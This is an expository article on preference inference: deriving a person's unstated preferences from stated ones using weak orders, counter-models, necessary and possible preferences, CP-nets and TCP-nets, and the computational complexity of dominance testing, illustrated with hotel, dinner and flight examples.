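# Preference inference: deriving unstated preferences from stated ones

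## What it means to infer a preference

Preference inference means deriving a person's unstated preferences from their stated ones. Most of the work on it comes from decision analysis, economics and knowledge representation, the branch of artificial intelligence that puts information into forms from which a program can draw conclusions. The method starts with an assumption about the general shape of the person's preferences. For instance, a program might assume that a traveller ranks hotels by a weighted sum of price and distance from the station, without assuming what the weights are. It then infers that she prefers one hotel to another if she would prefer it under every set of weights consistent with her stated preferences.

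Preference inference is needed because people will answer only a few questions about what they prefer. A product with ten features, each with three possible values, has 59,049 versions and about 1.7 billion pairs of versions, more than anyone will compare. Wilson (2014), in *Preference Inference Based on Lexicographic Models*, observes that users can only rarely express all their preferences explicitly, and Wilson, George and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Computation and Complexity of Preference Inference Based on Hierarchical Models*, point to users' "limited patience" for being asked. Decision analysts face the same problem. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) first assumes a decision maker who answers every question and "never gets tired", then has to drop that assumption and work with incomplete answers. A conversational recommender system shows a few products,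 takes the user's reaction and shows a few more. It must choose the next batch after perhaps one or two reactions, so any sound reason for ranking one option above another is useful.

### Alternatives and preference statements

*Alternatives* are the things a person compares, and a program needs a description of each. An *attribute* is a feature that takes one of several values, and the program may have no information about which value the person likes best. For example, some hotel guests want to be in the centre of town, while others want somewhere quiet. A *criterion* is a feature whose numerical score and better direction are both known, such as price, where lower is better.

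Wilson's running example has a user looking for a hotel in a city. Hotels have three attributes: Quality (budget, medium or luxury), Location (city, meaning the centre, or not city) and Pool (pool or no pool). That makes twelve possible hotels. The program holds three *preference statements*:

1. (luxury, city, no pool) ≥ (medium, not city, pool)
2. pool ≥ no pool, all else equal
3. (medium, city, pool) ≥ (luxury, not city, pool)

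a ≥ b means that a is at least as good as b. This is a *non-strict* preference because it allows a tie, while the *strict* preference a > b means that a is better. Statement 1 comes from the user, who preferred the Morgan Hotel, a luxury place in the centre without a pool, to the Three Bells, a medium one outside the centre with a pool. Statement 2 is a general rule already in the system, and statement 3 is another of the user's own comparisons.

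Statements 1 and 3 each concern one pair of hotels. Statement 2 covers six pairs, one for each combination of quality and location, because an *all-else-equal* (or *ceteris paribus*) statement compares only alternatives that match on every other attribute. Without that restriction, the rule would rank every hotel with a pool at least as high as every hotel without one, a much stronger claim covering 36 pairs. Wilson's notation allows both readings and those in between, because each rule lists the attributes that must match. With twenty two-valued attributes, one all-else-equal rule about a single attribute replaces more than half a million separate comparisons.

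The twelve hotels form 66 pairs, and the three statements directly cover eight of them. No statement directly ranks the budget, medium and luxury categories. What the program can infer about the other 58 pairs depends on what it assumes about the user.

### Models, and the definition of inference

The weakest assumption in common use is that the user's preferences form a *weak order*, which is a ranking that allows ties. *Preference Modelling*, by Öztürk, Tsoukiàs and Vincke, defines a weak order as a relation that is reflexive (a ≥ a), transitive (if a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then a ≥ c) and complete (for any a and b, a ≥ b or b ≥ a, or both). If a ≥ b holds and b ≥ a does not, then a > b. If both hold, a and b tie.

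People's preferences do not always form weak orders. Öztürk and colleagues call the transitivity of ties "empirically falsifiable" and recall a well-known example about sweetened tea. A drinker cannot taste the difference that one more grain of sugar makes, so each cup ties with the next, yet the first and last cups taste clearly different. Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson (2023), in *Modal preference structures*, cite a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky that reliably led people to violate the transitivity of strict preference, and they trace doubts about completeness back to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944. Most work on preference inference still assumes weak orders, and the main computational shortcut, described below, depends on that assumption.

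A *preference model* is one complete candidate for the user's preference relation, for example one particular ranking of the twelve hotels. The *model class* is the set of all the candidates that the assumption allows. A model *satisfies* a comparison if it ranks the two alternatives that way, and it satisfies a rule if it does so for every pair the rule covers. It satisfies a set of statements, for which the literature writes Γ, if it satisfies each of them. The central definition is then short:

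> Statements Γ imply a preference φ, relative to a model class M, if every model in M that satisfies Γ also satisfies φ.

When that condition holds, φ is an *inferred preference*. If one of the models in M represents the user's true preferences and her statements are correct, then that model satisfies Γ, so φ is true of her.

Wilson and colleagues give a case small enough to work by hand. Three alternatives have costs on three criteria, and lower is better:

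| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each model in the class arranges some or all of the criteria in levels of importance, and several criteria may share a level. To compare two alternatives, the model adds up each one's costs at the top level and goes down to the next level only if the totals are equal.

Suppose the user states a ≥ b, and lower scores are better. The model with criteria 1 and 2 together at the top and criterion 3 below ranks b above a, because a and b both score 2 at the top level and b scores lower on criterion 3. The statement rules this model out. The model that uses criterion 1 alone is consistent with the statement, since a scores 0 and b scores 2. So is the model that uses only the sum of criteria 1 and 2, where a and b tie. These two models disagree about b and c. On criterion 1 alone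 c is better, by 1 to 2, while on the sum b is better, by 2 to 3. The statement therefore implies neither b ≥ c nor c ≥ b. It does imply a ≥ c, because a does at least as well as c in every model consistent with the statement.

If the user states the strict preference a > b, that also rules out the model in which a and b tie, so c > b follows.

### Inference as a search for a counter-model

A program looks for one exception instead of checking every model, which would be impractical even for twelve hotels. There are about 28 billion weak orders on twelve alternatives, and a class with adjustable numerical weights has infinitely many models.

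This works because, in a weak order, a ≥ b fails exactly when b > a holds. Completeness means that at least one of a ≥ b and b ≥ a is true, so if a ≥ b is false, b ≥ a is true. Those two facts together define b > a. Conversely, b > a rules out a ≥ b by definition. So the negation of a comparison is another comparison, which a program can add to the list of statements.

Call a set of statements *consistent* if at least one model in the class satisfies all of them. Then:

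> Γ implies a ≥ b if and only if Γ together with b > a is inconsistent.

For the proof, suppose first that Γ implies a ≥ b. Every model that satisfies Γ then satisfies a ≥ b, so none satisfies b > a, and the enlarged set is inconsistent. Conversely, suppose that the enlarged set is inconsistent. Then any model that satisfies Γ fails b > a, and therefore satisfies a ≥ b. To test a strict preference a > b, one adds b ≥ a. Wilson and colleagues prove the result for their models with levels, but the argument requires only that the models be weak orders.

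If the enlarged set is consistent, any model that satisfies it is a *counter-model*. It fits everything the user said but ranks the queried pair the other way. In the table above, the sum of criteria 1 and 2 is a counter-model to the claim that a ≥ b implies c ≥ b.

Rules need more care than single comparisons. The negation of statement 2 is that, for at least one of the six combinations of quality and location, the hotel without a pool is strictly better, and no single comparison expresses that. A program can test the six pairs one at a time, since a rule follows exactly when each of its pairs does, but the number of pairs soon becomes too large. Wilson and George (2024), in *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages Based On Lexicographic Models*, therefore extend the language of statements to include negations, so that queries about whole rules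 can also be answered by checking consistency.

If Γ is inconsistent, no model satisfies it, so every preference follows vacuously, along with its opposite. These inferences are worthless, so a program has to check Γ for consistency first. Some classes of models include one that ranks all alternatives as equal. This model satisfies every non-strict statement, as *Towards Fast Algorithms for the Preference Consistency Problem Based on Hierarchical Models* (2024) points out, so in those classes non-strict statements can never contradict one another. They can also never imply a strict preference, because the all-equal model is always a counter-model.

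### What a smaller model class does

Shrinking the model class never loses an inference and often adds some. Suppose that Γ implies φ relative to M, and let M′ be a subclass of M. Every model in M′ that satisfies Γ is also in M, so it satisfies φ, and Γ therefore implies φ relative to M′ too. Shrinking M to M′ adds an inference from Γ to φ when M contains models that satisfy Γ but not φ, and M′ excludes all of them.

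The table shows the effect. If we restrict the class to *lexicographic* models, in which no two criteria share a level, the statement a ≥ b rules out models that start with criterion 2 or 3, since b beats a on each of them. That leaves the models that start with criterion 1 and the empty model, which uses no criteria and ranks everything equal. All of them satisfy c ≥ b, which the larger class left open. With the strict statement a > b, the restriction also strengthens the inferred preference a ≥ c to a > c.

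Statements that are consistent with a smaller class of models are also consistent with a larger class that contains it, but the reverse can fail. *Towards Fast Algorithms for the Preference Consistency Problem Based on Hierarchical Models* shows this for three kinds of model: statements that fit a lexicographic model also fit a model with shared levels, and statements that fit a model with shared levels also fit some weighted average of the scores. A program that assumes more about the user therefore infers more, but it runs a greater risk that her statements fit none of the models it allows. It also runs a greater risk that its assumptions about her are wrong, in which case some of its conclusions may be false. Wilson calls inference from small classes "adventurous" and recommends it when the user has said very little and the program needs some basis for showing one option before another.

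Adding a statement has the same effect on inference as choosing a smaller class of models, because it can rule out models but never add them. A program therefore never has to withdraw an inference when the user adds a statement, unless the new statement makes the set of statements inconsistent.

### Why some pairs stay undecided

Each model is a set of ranked pairs, and Γ implies a ≥ b exactly when that pair belongs to every model that satisfies Γ. The inferred relation is thus the intersection of these rankings. It is reflexive and transitive because each ranking is. If every model that satisfies Γ contains a ≥ b and b ≥ c, then every one also contains a ≥ c.

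The intersection of complete rankings need not be complete. If one model has a > b and another has b > a, the inferred relation does not include the pair in either direction. This differs from an inferred tie, where every model has both a ≥ b and b ≥ a. Decision analysts also often mean something else when they call two alternatives incomparable. Öztürk and colleagues list several sources of incomparability, including a decision maker's own conflicting preferences. In preference inference, every model ranks every pair, so the user is assumed to have a view about a and b that the program cannot work out.

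In general, inferred relations are guaranteed only to be reflexive and transitive. Öztürk and colleagues report a classical result that every reflexive and transitive relation on a finite set is the intersection of some collection of weak orders. Any such relation could therefore be the inferred one, given a suitable model class. Any further structure in a particular application's inferences comes from the model class or the user's statements.

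### Necessary and possible preferences

Decision analysts arrived at the same idea under different names. In *Ordinal regression revisited*, Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008) assume that a decision maker scores alternatives with an additive value function, which sums a separate score for each criterion. A preference is *necessary* if a is at least as good as b under all the functions that fit her statements, and *possible* if this holds under at least one. A necessary preference is the same thing as an inferred preference. A program can test a possible preference more directly than a necessary one, by adding a ≥ b to the statements and checking whether any function still fits.

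Given consistent statements, every necessary preference is possible, and for any pair, either a ≥ b is necessary or b ≥ a is possible. Both can hold at once, for example when a and b tie in every model. The preference a ≥ b is necessary exactly when b > a is impossible.

Possible preference is complete, since any single surviving model ranks every pair. But possible preferences cannot in general be chained. If two models survive, one with the order c, a, b from best to worst and the other with b, c, a, then a ≥ b is possible by the first model and b ≥ c by the second, but a ≥ c is impossible because c beats a in both. A necessary preference can be chained with a possible one. If a ≥ b holds in every surviving model and b ≥ c holds in some model, then a ≥ c holds in that same model.

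Giarlotta and Greco (2013), in *Necessary and possible preference structures*, showed that these properties fully characterize necessary and possible preferences. As Carpentiere and colleagues restate it, the theorem applies to any two relations that meet four conditions: the smaller is reflexive and transitive, the larger contains it, the two chain together as just described, and for every pair a and b, either a ≥ b is in the smaller or b ≥ a is in the larger. Some non-empty family of weak orders then has the smaller relation as its intersection and the larger as its union. The family can describe one uncertain user, or it can be the rankings of several people, in which case a necessary preference is one they all share. The terms "necessary" and "possible" match "necessarily" and "possibly" in modal logic.

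Greco and colleagues note that as the user makes more statements, the necessary relation grows and the possible relation shrinks, so the two converge. Even before the first statement, an alternative that scores at least as well as another on every criterion is necessarily at least as good, because the model class fixes which direction is better on each criterion.

This separates preference inference from most *preference learning*, where a program looks for the one model that best fits the data and ranks everything by it. A single model gives an answer for every pair, but several models may fit equally well. In the table, after the statement a ≥ b, a program could use criterion 1 alone and rank c above b, or use the sum of criteria 1 and 2 and rank b above c. Both models fit the statement, and the resulting ranking doesn't show that it depended on the choice between them. Preference inference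 uses the whole set of fitting models, so it leaves b and c undecided. Greco and colleagues object that picking one fitting function is either arbitrary or a burden on the decision maker, who would have to interpret the shapes of the functions to choose among them.

### The cost of an answer

Whether inference is practical depends on how quickly a program can answer the consistency question, and that speed varies enormously with the model class. Four terms from complexity theory describe the range.

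- An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.
- A yes-or-no problem is *NP-complete* if every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and if a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would provide one for every other problem with such proofs.
- A problem is *coNP-complete* if the same holds with "no" in place of "yes".
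- A problem is *PSPACE-complete* if it is among the hardest of those that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.

Finding 300 people on a social network who are all friends with one another is a standard example of an NP-complete problem, used by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all groups of that size. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. As of December 2026, nobody knows which is true, though Fortnow and most of his colleagues expect that none does. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as those in NP and coNP, and probably harder.

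Consistency fits the NP pattern when models are compact, since a model that satisfies the statements proves a "yes". Inference then fits the coNP pattern, since a counter-model is a short proof of a "no". Wilson and colleagues use this fact for their models with levels, because a program can check in polynomial time that such a model satisfies Γ and fails the query. A "yes" has no comparably short proof in general, because it is a claim about every model. Some kinds of models are not compact, however. Twenty two-valued attributes generate more than a million alternatives, so a counter-model that ranks all of them could take too long to write down.

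These classifications concern the worst case. Fortnow points out that even if no fast general algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, existing solvers may still do well on the instances people care about. A coNP-complete inference problem can therefore be manageable for a user with five statements and a few dozen hotels. If an inference problem can be solved in polynomial time, the computing time is guaranteed to grow at most polynomially with the number of statements and attributes.

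## Assuming only a ranking

If a program assumes only that the traveller has some weak order over the hotels, and treats every weak order as a candidate, it can infer unstated preferences only by transitivity. It can infer a ≥ b exactly when a chain of stated comparisons leads from a to b.

### Inference by chains

Non-strict statements can be written out as a list of every comparison they cover, so an all-else-equal rule becomes a list of pairs. The *reflexive and transitive closure* of this list contains a ≥ a for every alternative a, and a ≥ b whenever listed comparisons form a chain from a to b, such as a ≥ c, c ≥ d, d ≥ b. Weak orders are reflexive and transitive, so every weak order that satisfies the statements contains the whole closure. Every comparison in the closure is therefore an inferred preference.

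To show that nothing else follows, we need a counter-model for every pair outside the closure. If no chain leads from a to b, we can add b ≥ a to the list without creating one. A chain from a to b that used the new comparison would, after its last use, have to get from a to b by the old comparisons alone, and we assumed that no such chain exists. So in the enlarged closure b ≥ a holds and a ≥ b does not, which makes b strictly better.

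The enlarged closure may still leave other pairs unranked, but Szpilrajn's theorem (1930) shows that the ranking can be completed. A *partial order* is a reflexive and transitive relation in which no two different elements tie, and the theorem states that every partial order extends to a total order, a complete ranking without ties. For a finite set, one can build the total order by repeatedly picking an alternative that no remaining alternative beats, placing it next in the ranking and removing it. Such an alternative always exists, because otherwise one could keep moving to a better alternative forever, which in a finite set would require a cycle, which a partial order rules out. Alternatives that tie in the closure go through the procedure as one group. The result is a weak order that satisfies every statement and ranks b above a, so a ≥ b does not follow from the statements.

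In the hotel example, statement 1 ranks (luxury, city, no pool) at least as high as (medium, not city, pool). Statement 2, applied to medium hotels outside the centre, ranks (medium, not city, pool) at least as high as (medium, not city, no pool). These two comparisons form a chain, from which Wilson concludes:

> (luxury, city, no pool) ≥ (medium, not city, no pool)

Only three other new preferences follow from the three statements. The luxury hotel in the centre with a pool is at least as good as either medium hotel outside the centre, and the medium hotel in the centre with a pool is at least as good as the luxury hotel outside the centre without one. With the new preference already derived and the eight pairs that the statements cover directly, this decides 12 of the 66 pairs. The other 54 stay undecided, including every pair of a budget hotel and a medium or luxury one.

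A set of comparisons is consistent exactly when no cycle contains a strict comparison. For example, a ≥ b, b ≥ c and c ≥ a form a cycle, but they are consistent because the user may find all three alternatives equally good. If the user instead states a > b, the other two comparisons contradict it, because they imply b ≥ a by transitivity. Conversely, if no cycle contains a strict comparison, then for each statement a > b the closure contains a ≥ b but not b ≥ a. Szpilrajn's procedure keeps a above b, so it produces a weak order that satisfies every comparison.

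If the stated preferences are consistent, a program can infer a > b exactly when a chain of stated comparisons leads from a to b and at least one of them is strict. A standard graph search finds such chains in time proportional to the number of alternatives plus the number of comparisons. The computation becomes difficult only when preferences are stated as rules that cover too many pairs to list.

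### Conditional preferences and CP-nets

Most everyday statements of preference apply only when other things are equal. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) quotes an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. While choosing a table with his wife, he told her that a round one is better than a square one, meaning a square one of similar height, wood, finish and price.

An unconditional all-else-equal rule assumes that the preference between two values of an attribute stays the same whatever values the other attributes take. Decision analysts call this *preferential independence*. Let x₁ and x₂ be any two values of one attribute, and let y₁ and y₂ be any two combinations of values of the others. The attribute is preferentially independent of the others if x₁y₁ ≥ x₂y₁ exactly when x₁y₂ ≥ x₂y₂. Many preferences don't meet this condition. For example, a diner may prefer white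 wine with fish soup but red wine with vegetable soup.

*Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 1999) introduced *CP-nets* (conditional preference networks) to handle such cases. For each attribute, the user names its *parents*, the other attributes that can affect her preference between its values. She then fills in a *conditional preference table*, which has a row ranking the attribute's values for each combination of parent values. A graph shows these dependencies with an arrow from each parent to its child.

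Every row is a conditional all-else-equal statement. Suppose a row ranks x above x′ when the parents have the values u. A ranking satisfies the row if it places uxy above ux′y for every combination y of values of the remaining attributes.

CP-nets can be compact. A CP-net with 20 two-valued attributes, each with at most two parents, needs at most 80 rows, and a row for an attribute with two parents covers 131,072 pairs.

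If the graph has no cycles, the rows never contradict one another. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by building a ranking that satisfies every row. An acyclic graph has at least one attribute without parents, so they first sort the alternatives by that attribute, from its best value to its worst. Within each group of alternatives that share a value, the remaining attributes form a smaller acyclic net, and they repeat the step until no attributes remain.

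### A dinner with three attributes

An example from the 2004 paper has three attributes, each with two values:

| Attribute | Parent | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Main course | none | meat > fish |
| Soup | main course | with meat, fish soup > vegetable soup; with fish, vegetable soup > fish soup |
| Wine | soup | with fish soup, white > red; with vegetable soup, red > white |

The diner likes meat best and does not want two fish courses. Her five rows directly cover 12 of the 28 pairs of dinners, and the two dinners in each of these pairs differ in a single attribute. Every other inferred preference comes from a chain of such single-value changes. For example, a program can show that (meat, vegetable soup, white) is better than (fish, fish soup, red) by starting from the worse dinner and improving it step by step:

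1. (fish, fish soup, red) to (fish, fish soup, white), because white is better with fish soup.
2. (fish, fish soup, white) to (fish, vegetable soup, white), because vegetable soup is better with a fish main course.
3. (fish, vegetable soup, white) to (meat, vegetable soup, white), because meat is better than fish.

Each step is called an *improving flip*. Boutilier and colleagues prove that in an acyclic CP-net, we can infer that alternative A is better than alternative B exactly when a sequence of improving flips leads from B to A. This is the closure result again, because the rows stand for a long list of strict comparisons, each changing one attribute, and a sequence of flips is a chain through that list.

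Chains settle 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners. The exception is (meat, vegetable soup, white) against (fish, vegetable soup, red). The only improving flip from the fish dinner replaces the fish with meat, giving (meat, vegetable soup, red). Further improvements lead to fish soup with red wine and then with white wine, so they never reach (meat, vegetable soup, white). No chain leads from the meat dinner to the fish dinner either, because no improving flip replaces meat with fish. Some rankings that fit the net therefore place the meat dinner higher, and others place the fish dinner higher.

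The undecided pair of dinners shows to what extent a CP-net ranks its attributes by importance. The fish dinner violates the diner's preference for the main course but satisfies her preferences for soup and wine. The meat dinner has the main course she prefers, but the wrong soup for meat and the wrong wine for that soup.

Going against one preference for a parent is always worse than going against one preference for its child. Suppose the main course is meat, and one dinner has fish soup and red wine while another has vegetable soup and red wine. The first has the wrong wine for its soup, and the second has the less preferred soup. They differ only in soup, so the first is better by the soup row. That soup matters more than wine follows from making soup a parent of wine and reading the rows as all-else-equal statements, though the diner never said so.

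When one outcome has two faults lower in the graph and another has one fault higher up, whether they can be ranked depends on the graph. In the dinner net, where soup depends on the main course and wine depends on soup, the pair is undecided. Suppose instead that soup and wine each depend directly on the main course. With meat, the diner prefers fish soup and white wine, and with fish, she prefers vegetable soup and red wine. Then (meat, vegetable soup, red) has two faults and (fish, vegetable soup, red) has one, but the meat dinner is better because the two differ only in the main course and she prefers meat.

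### Finding a good alternative

Finding the best alternative in an acyclic CP-net is easy. An algorithm goes through the attributes, parents before children, and assigns each its most preferred value given the values already chosen for its parents. For the dinner, this gives meat, then fish soup, then white wine. This takes time proportional to the number of attributes, and it still works if the user fixes some values in advance.

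Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that used this method to lay out medical records. A physician's preferences covered a CT scan, X-rays, a graph and written notes. The physician preferred to hide the CT scan and, when it was hidden, to show the X-ray divided into regions. If a reader zoomed in on one part of the CT scan, the program kept that choice fixed and recomputed the rest of the layout, replacing the divided X-ray with the plain image and adding a summary of the notes.

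It is also easy to order a list of alternatives without contradicting any inferred preference. One can compare two alternatives, a and b, by looking for attributes on which they differ but whose ancestors (parents, their parents and so on) all have the same values in both. If a has the better value on such an attribute, at least one ranking that fits the net puts a above b, so a is possibly preferred to b in the sense of the previous section. Two different alternatives always have at least one such attribute, so the test always finds a possible preference in at least one direction.

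The test can miss possible preferences. For the undecided pair of dinners, it shows that the meat dinner may be better but not that the fish dinner may be. Still, Boutilier and colleagues prove that the test's answers are enough to sort m alternatives with n attributes in time proportional to nm². A shop could use this method to list fifty products without placing any product below one that the customer's statements imply is worse. But if the statements don't decide between two products, their order in the list is arbitrary.

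### Testing one preference

*Dominance testing*, which means deciding whether the net implies that a is better than b, is much harder. The difficulty depends on the shape of the graph. The results for acyclic nets in this table come from Boutilier and colleagues, and the last row comes from *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008). All the results are for attributes with two values.

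| Shape of the graph | Difficulty of dominance testing |
|---|---|
| Tree: each attribute has at most one parent, and there are no cycles | Time proportional to n² |
| Polytree: no loops, even when arrows count in both directions | Polynomial time, if the number of parents has a fixed limit |
| Singly connected: at most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic graph | At least NP-hard |
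| Any graph, including those with cycles | PSPACE-complete |

In a tree, a program can build the chain without undoing a step, because each change it makes is one that any successful chain would also have to make at some point. It starts from the supposedly worse alternative and sets aside any attribute at the bottom of the tree that already has its target value. Then it improves an attribute that can be improved when none of the attributes below it can. It repeats these two steps until it has set every attribute aside, in which case the preference holds, or until it can find no such attribute to improve, in which case the preference does not hold.

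An attribute with two parents can lead the program into a dead end. For example, a user choosing an evening outfit prefers black to white for both jacket and trousers. She prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match, and a white shirt if they do not. The program must determine whether (black jacket, white trousers, white shirt) is better than (white jacket, white trousers, red shirt). Starting from the second outfit, it can change the jacket to black. The jacket and trousers then no longer match, so it can change the shirt to white, which completes the chain. If it changes the trousers to black first, it can never change them back to the white that the target requires, so it has to return to the start and try the jacket. In a polytree, an algorithm from planning research handles such choices in polynomial time.

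In singly connected graphs, the choices can encode any instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to variables makes every condition in a list hold, where each condition involves at most three variables. Two attributes represent each variable. Each can improve once, and the variable counts as true or false according to which improves first. Each condition has its own attribute, which can improve only while the two attributes for some variable are in a state that makes the condition hold. A complete chain of improvements then exists exactly when some assignment makes every condition hold. No attribute in this construction has more than six parents.

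Several techniques shorten the search in practice. Once the attributes at the bottom of an acyclic graph have their target values, the program can stop changing them, because no other attribute depends on them. It can also check in advance which values each attribute could pass through, which sometimes lets it reject a query immediately. For example, if pool > no pool holds unconditionally, no sequence of improvements turns a hotel with a pool into one without.

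The direction of the search also affects how much work it takes. A program that starts from (fish, fish soup, red) and looks for improvements leading to (meat, vegetable soup, white) has six branches to search, and only one path reaches the target. If it starts from (meat, vegetable soup, white) and makes the dinner worse, it has only one possible change at each step and reaches the other dinner in three steps. In 1999 Boutilier and colleagues reported that none of the natural examples they had seen required much search, and that the hard cases tended to be "intricate and obscure".

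### Why chains can be long

A chain can be much longer than the number of attributes on which two alternatives differ. Compare (meat, fish soup, red) with (fish, fish soup, white) in the dinner net. They differ in main course and wine, but the shortest chain from the second to the first has four steps:

1. Change the soup to vegetable, which is better with a fish main course.
2. Change the wine to red, which is better with vegetable soup.
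3. Change the main course to meat.
4. Change the soup back to fish, which is better with meat.

The wine can change from white to red only while the soup is vegetable, so the soup has to change and later change back. In longer nets these changes add up, because when an attribute has to change back and forth several times, its parent usually has to change between those moves, and so does the parent's parent.

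Boutilier and colleagues show that, when attributes are two-valued and a chain has no superfluous steps, an attribute changes at most one more time than all its children combined. In a singly connected graph of n attributes, no attribute therefore changes more than n times, so the chain has at most n² steps. A chain this short can serve as proof of a "yes" answer, so dominance testing in these graphs is in NP. Even so, some nets of 2k + 1 attributes in a single line have pairs whose shortest chain takes (k + 1)² steps. That is four steps with three attributes, as in the dinner, and 2,601 with 101 attributes.

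When many paths run between the same attributes, the limit grows exponentially. Suppose every attribute is a parent of all the attributes after it. The last attribute can change at most once, the one before it at most twice, the one before that at most four times, and so on, doubling each time. With twenty attributes, the first can change at most 524,288 times. These are only upper limits, but Boutilier and colleagues report that some queries in densely connected acyclic nets require chains on the order of 2 to the power n/2 steps long, where n is the number of attributes. For forty attributes, that is about a million steps.

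Long chains also make it hard to determine the problem's complexity class. A chain proves that a preference follows, but it may have exponentially many steps, and a counter-model has to rank exponentially many alternatives. In 2004 Boutilier and colleagues left open whether dominance testing in acyclic nets with two-valued attributes is in NP or harder. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), which uses CP-nets to represent people's judgements about jumping a queue, still describes dominance testing as computationally difficult.

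### Nets with cycles

Some natural preferences produce a graph with a cycle. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and who prefers red wine if the food is meat and white if it is fish. Food and wine are therefore parents of each other. Her preferences are still consistent, because meat with red and fish with white are each better than both mismatched meals, and neither is ranked above the other. No acyclic CP-net produces this ordering, since an acyclic net always has a single best alternative.

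Other nets with cycles are inconsistent. Suppose the diner still prefers meat when the wine is red and fish when it is white, but now prefers white wine with meat and red wine with fish. Starting from fish with red wine, she would rather switch to meat, then to white wine, then to fish, and then back to red wine. This returns her to the first meal through a cycle of strict preferences.

Statements of indifference can create the same problem even when the graph has no cycle. Suppose a diner is indifferent between meat and fish, all else equal, but prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Then meat with red is better than meat with white, which is as good as fish with white, which is better than fish with red, which is as good as meat with red. This makes meat with red better than itself, so the statements are inconsistent. She probably meant only that the wine should match the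 food, which the consistent cyclic net above expresses.

Researchers disagree about how much cyclic nets matter. Boutilier and colleagues find it difficult to think of reasonable ones outside a few applications, and suggest merging the attributes in a cycle into one. Food and wine would become a single attribute with four values. Merging works well for two attributes, but the table grows quickly with longer cycles, and ten two-valued attributes would become one with 1,024 values. Goldsmith and colleagues argue that acyclic nets cannot express people's preferences even in some simple cases.

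For nets that may have cycles, Goldsmith and colleagues proved that dominance testing and consistency checking are both PSPACE-complete. Neither problem can be harder than PSPACE, because a program can explore a chain one flip at a time and store only its starting point and current position, which takes little memory even if the chain is very long.

To show that dominance testing is as hard as anything in PSPACE, they translated planning problems into CP-nets. A planning problem consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with conditions and effects, and the question is whether some sequence of actions reaches the goal. Tom Bylander had proved in 1994 that this is PSPACE-complete. The translation has four steps:

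1. Add a counter that goes up by one with every action and stops at 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of variables in the original problem. The counter never goes down, so no sequence of actions returns to an earlier state. It also leaves enough room for a solution, since a shortest plan never visits the same state twice.
2. Split every action with several effects into smaller actions that change one variable each.
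3. Turn each action into a preference rule. An action that makes a variable true under certain conditions becomes the rule that, under those conditions, true is better than false, all else equal.
4. Give every variable a copy, and arrange the preferences so that the copy changes first and the variable follows. This fills the gaps in the preference tables and produces a complete CP-net.

A plan that reaches the goal is now a chain of improving flips. The counter ensures that the net is always consistent, so dominance testing remains PSPACE-complete even when the user's stated preferences are known not to contradict each other.

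The result depends partly on how the program stores the net. In the fourth step, the copies have almost every other attribute as a parent, so their tables would be exponentially large if written out row by row. Goldsmith and colleagues avoid this by storing the conditions as logical formulas. In 2008 they did not know whether the problems stay PSPACE-complete when the number of parents has a fixed limit. But the first three steps already produce a list of simple if-then rules that leaves some preferences unspecified, and dominance testing for such lists is also PSPACE-complete. Users who state only some of their preferences give a program this kind of list.

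### Adding importance

A CP-net gives parents priority over their children, but no priority between attributes that do not depend on each other. If a traveller prefers morning flights to evening flights and British Airways to Air France, and neither preference depends on the other, the net does not rank a morning flight with Air France against an evening flight with British Airways.

*On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony, 2006) extends CP-nets to *TCP-nets*, or tradeoff-enhanced CP-nets, in which the user can also state that one attribute is more important than another. If she states that departure time is more important than airline, any flight at a better time beats any flight at a worse time, whatever their airlines, as long as the other attributes are equal. The morning flight with Air France is then better.

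Importance can also depend on other attributes. *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* (2004) gives the example of a traveller for whom departure time matters more than airline if she is flying business class. A TCP-net therefore has three types of connection. An arrow from parent to child works as in a CP-net, a second type of arrow means one attribute is always more important than another, and a plain line means the relative importance of two attributes depends on others. Each plain line has a *conditional importance table*, which lists when each of the two attributes is more important.

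Nic Wilson's *conditional preference theories*, which he set out most fully in a 2011 paper, generalize both kinds of net. A statement in such a theory has the form

> u : x > x′ [W]

and means that, given the values u, x is better than x′ whatever the values of the attributes in W, if all remaining attributes are equal. If W is empty, this is a row of a CP-net. If W contains one attribute, the statement also makes the attribute with the values x and x′ more important than that one, as in a TCP-net. W can also contain several attributes at once.

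For the hotels, this allows versions of the pool rule that cover more pairs than the all-else-equal version, which covers 6, and fewer than the unrestricted version, which covers 36. The rule covers 12 pairs if W contains only Location and 18 if W contains only Quality.

These extensions let users say more, but they do not make inference easier in the worst case. Goldsmith and colleagues show that their PSPACE results also apply to TCP-nets and to Wilson's language. *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences* proposes avoiding this complexity by compiling a TCP-net into a numerical score for each alternative. Comparing two scores is fast, but the scores represent only one of the rankings that fit the statements. Wilson instead keeps inference but allows only rankings based on conditional priorities among the attributes, so that inference takes polynomial time.

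### Why so little follows

Wilson describes assuming only a ranking as cautious and says it leads to "rather weak inferences". They are weak because a preference between two alternatives does not by itself imply the same preference between a similar pair. Suppose a traveller prefers a luxury hotel in the centre to a medium one outside it when neither has a pool. Some weak orders consistent with this preference reverse it when both hotels have pools, even though it seems reasonable to expect the same preference. The program can infer that she still prefers the luxury hotel only if a chain of her statements leads to that conclusion.

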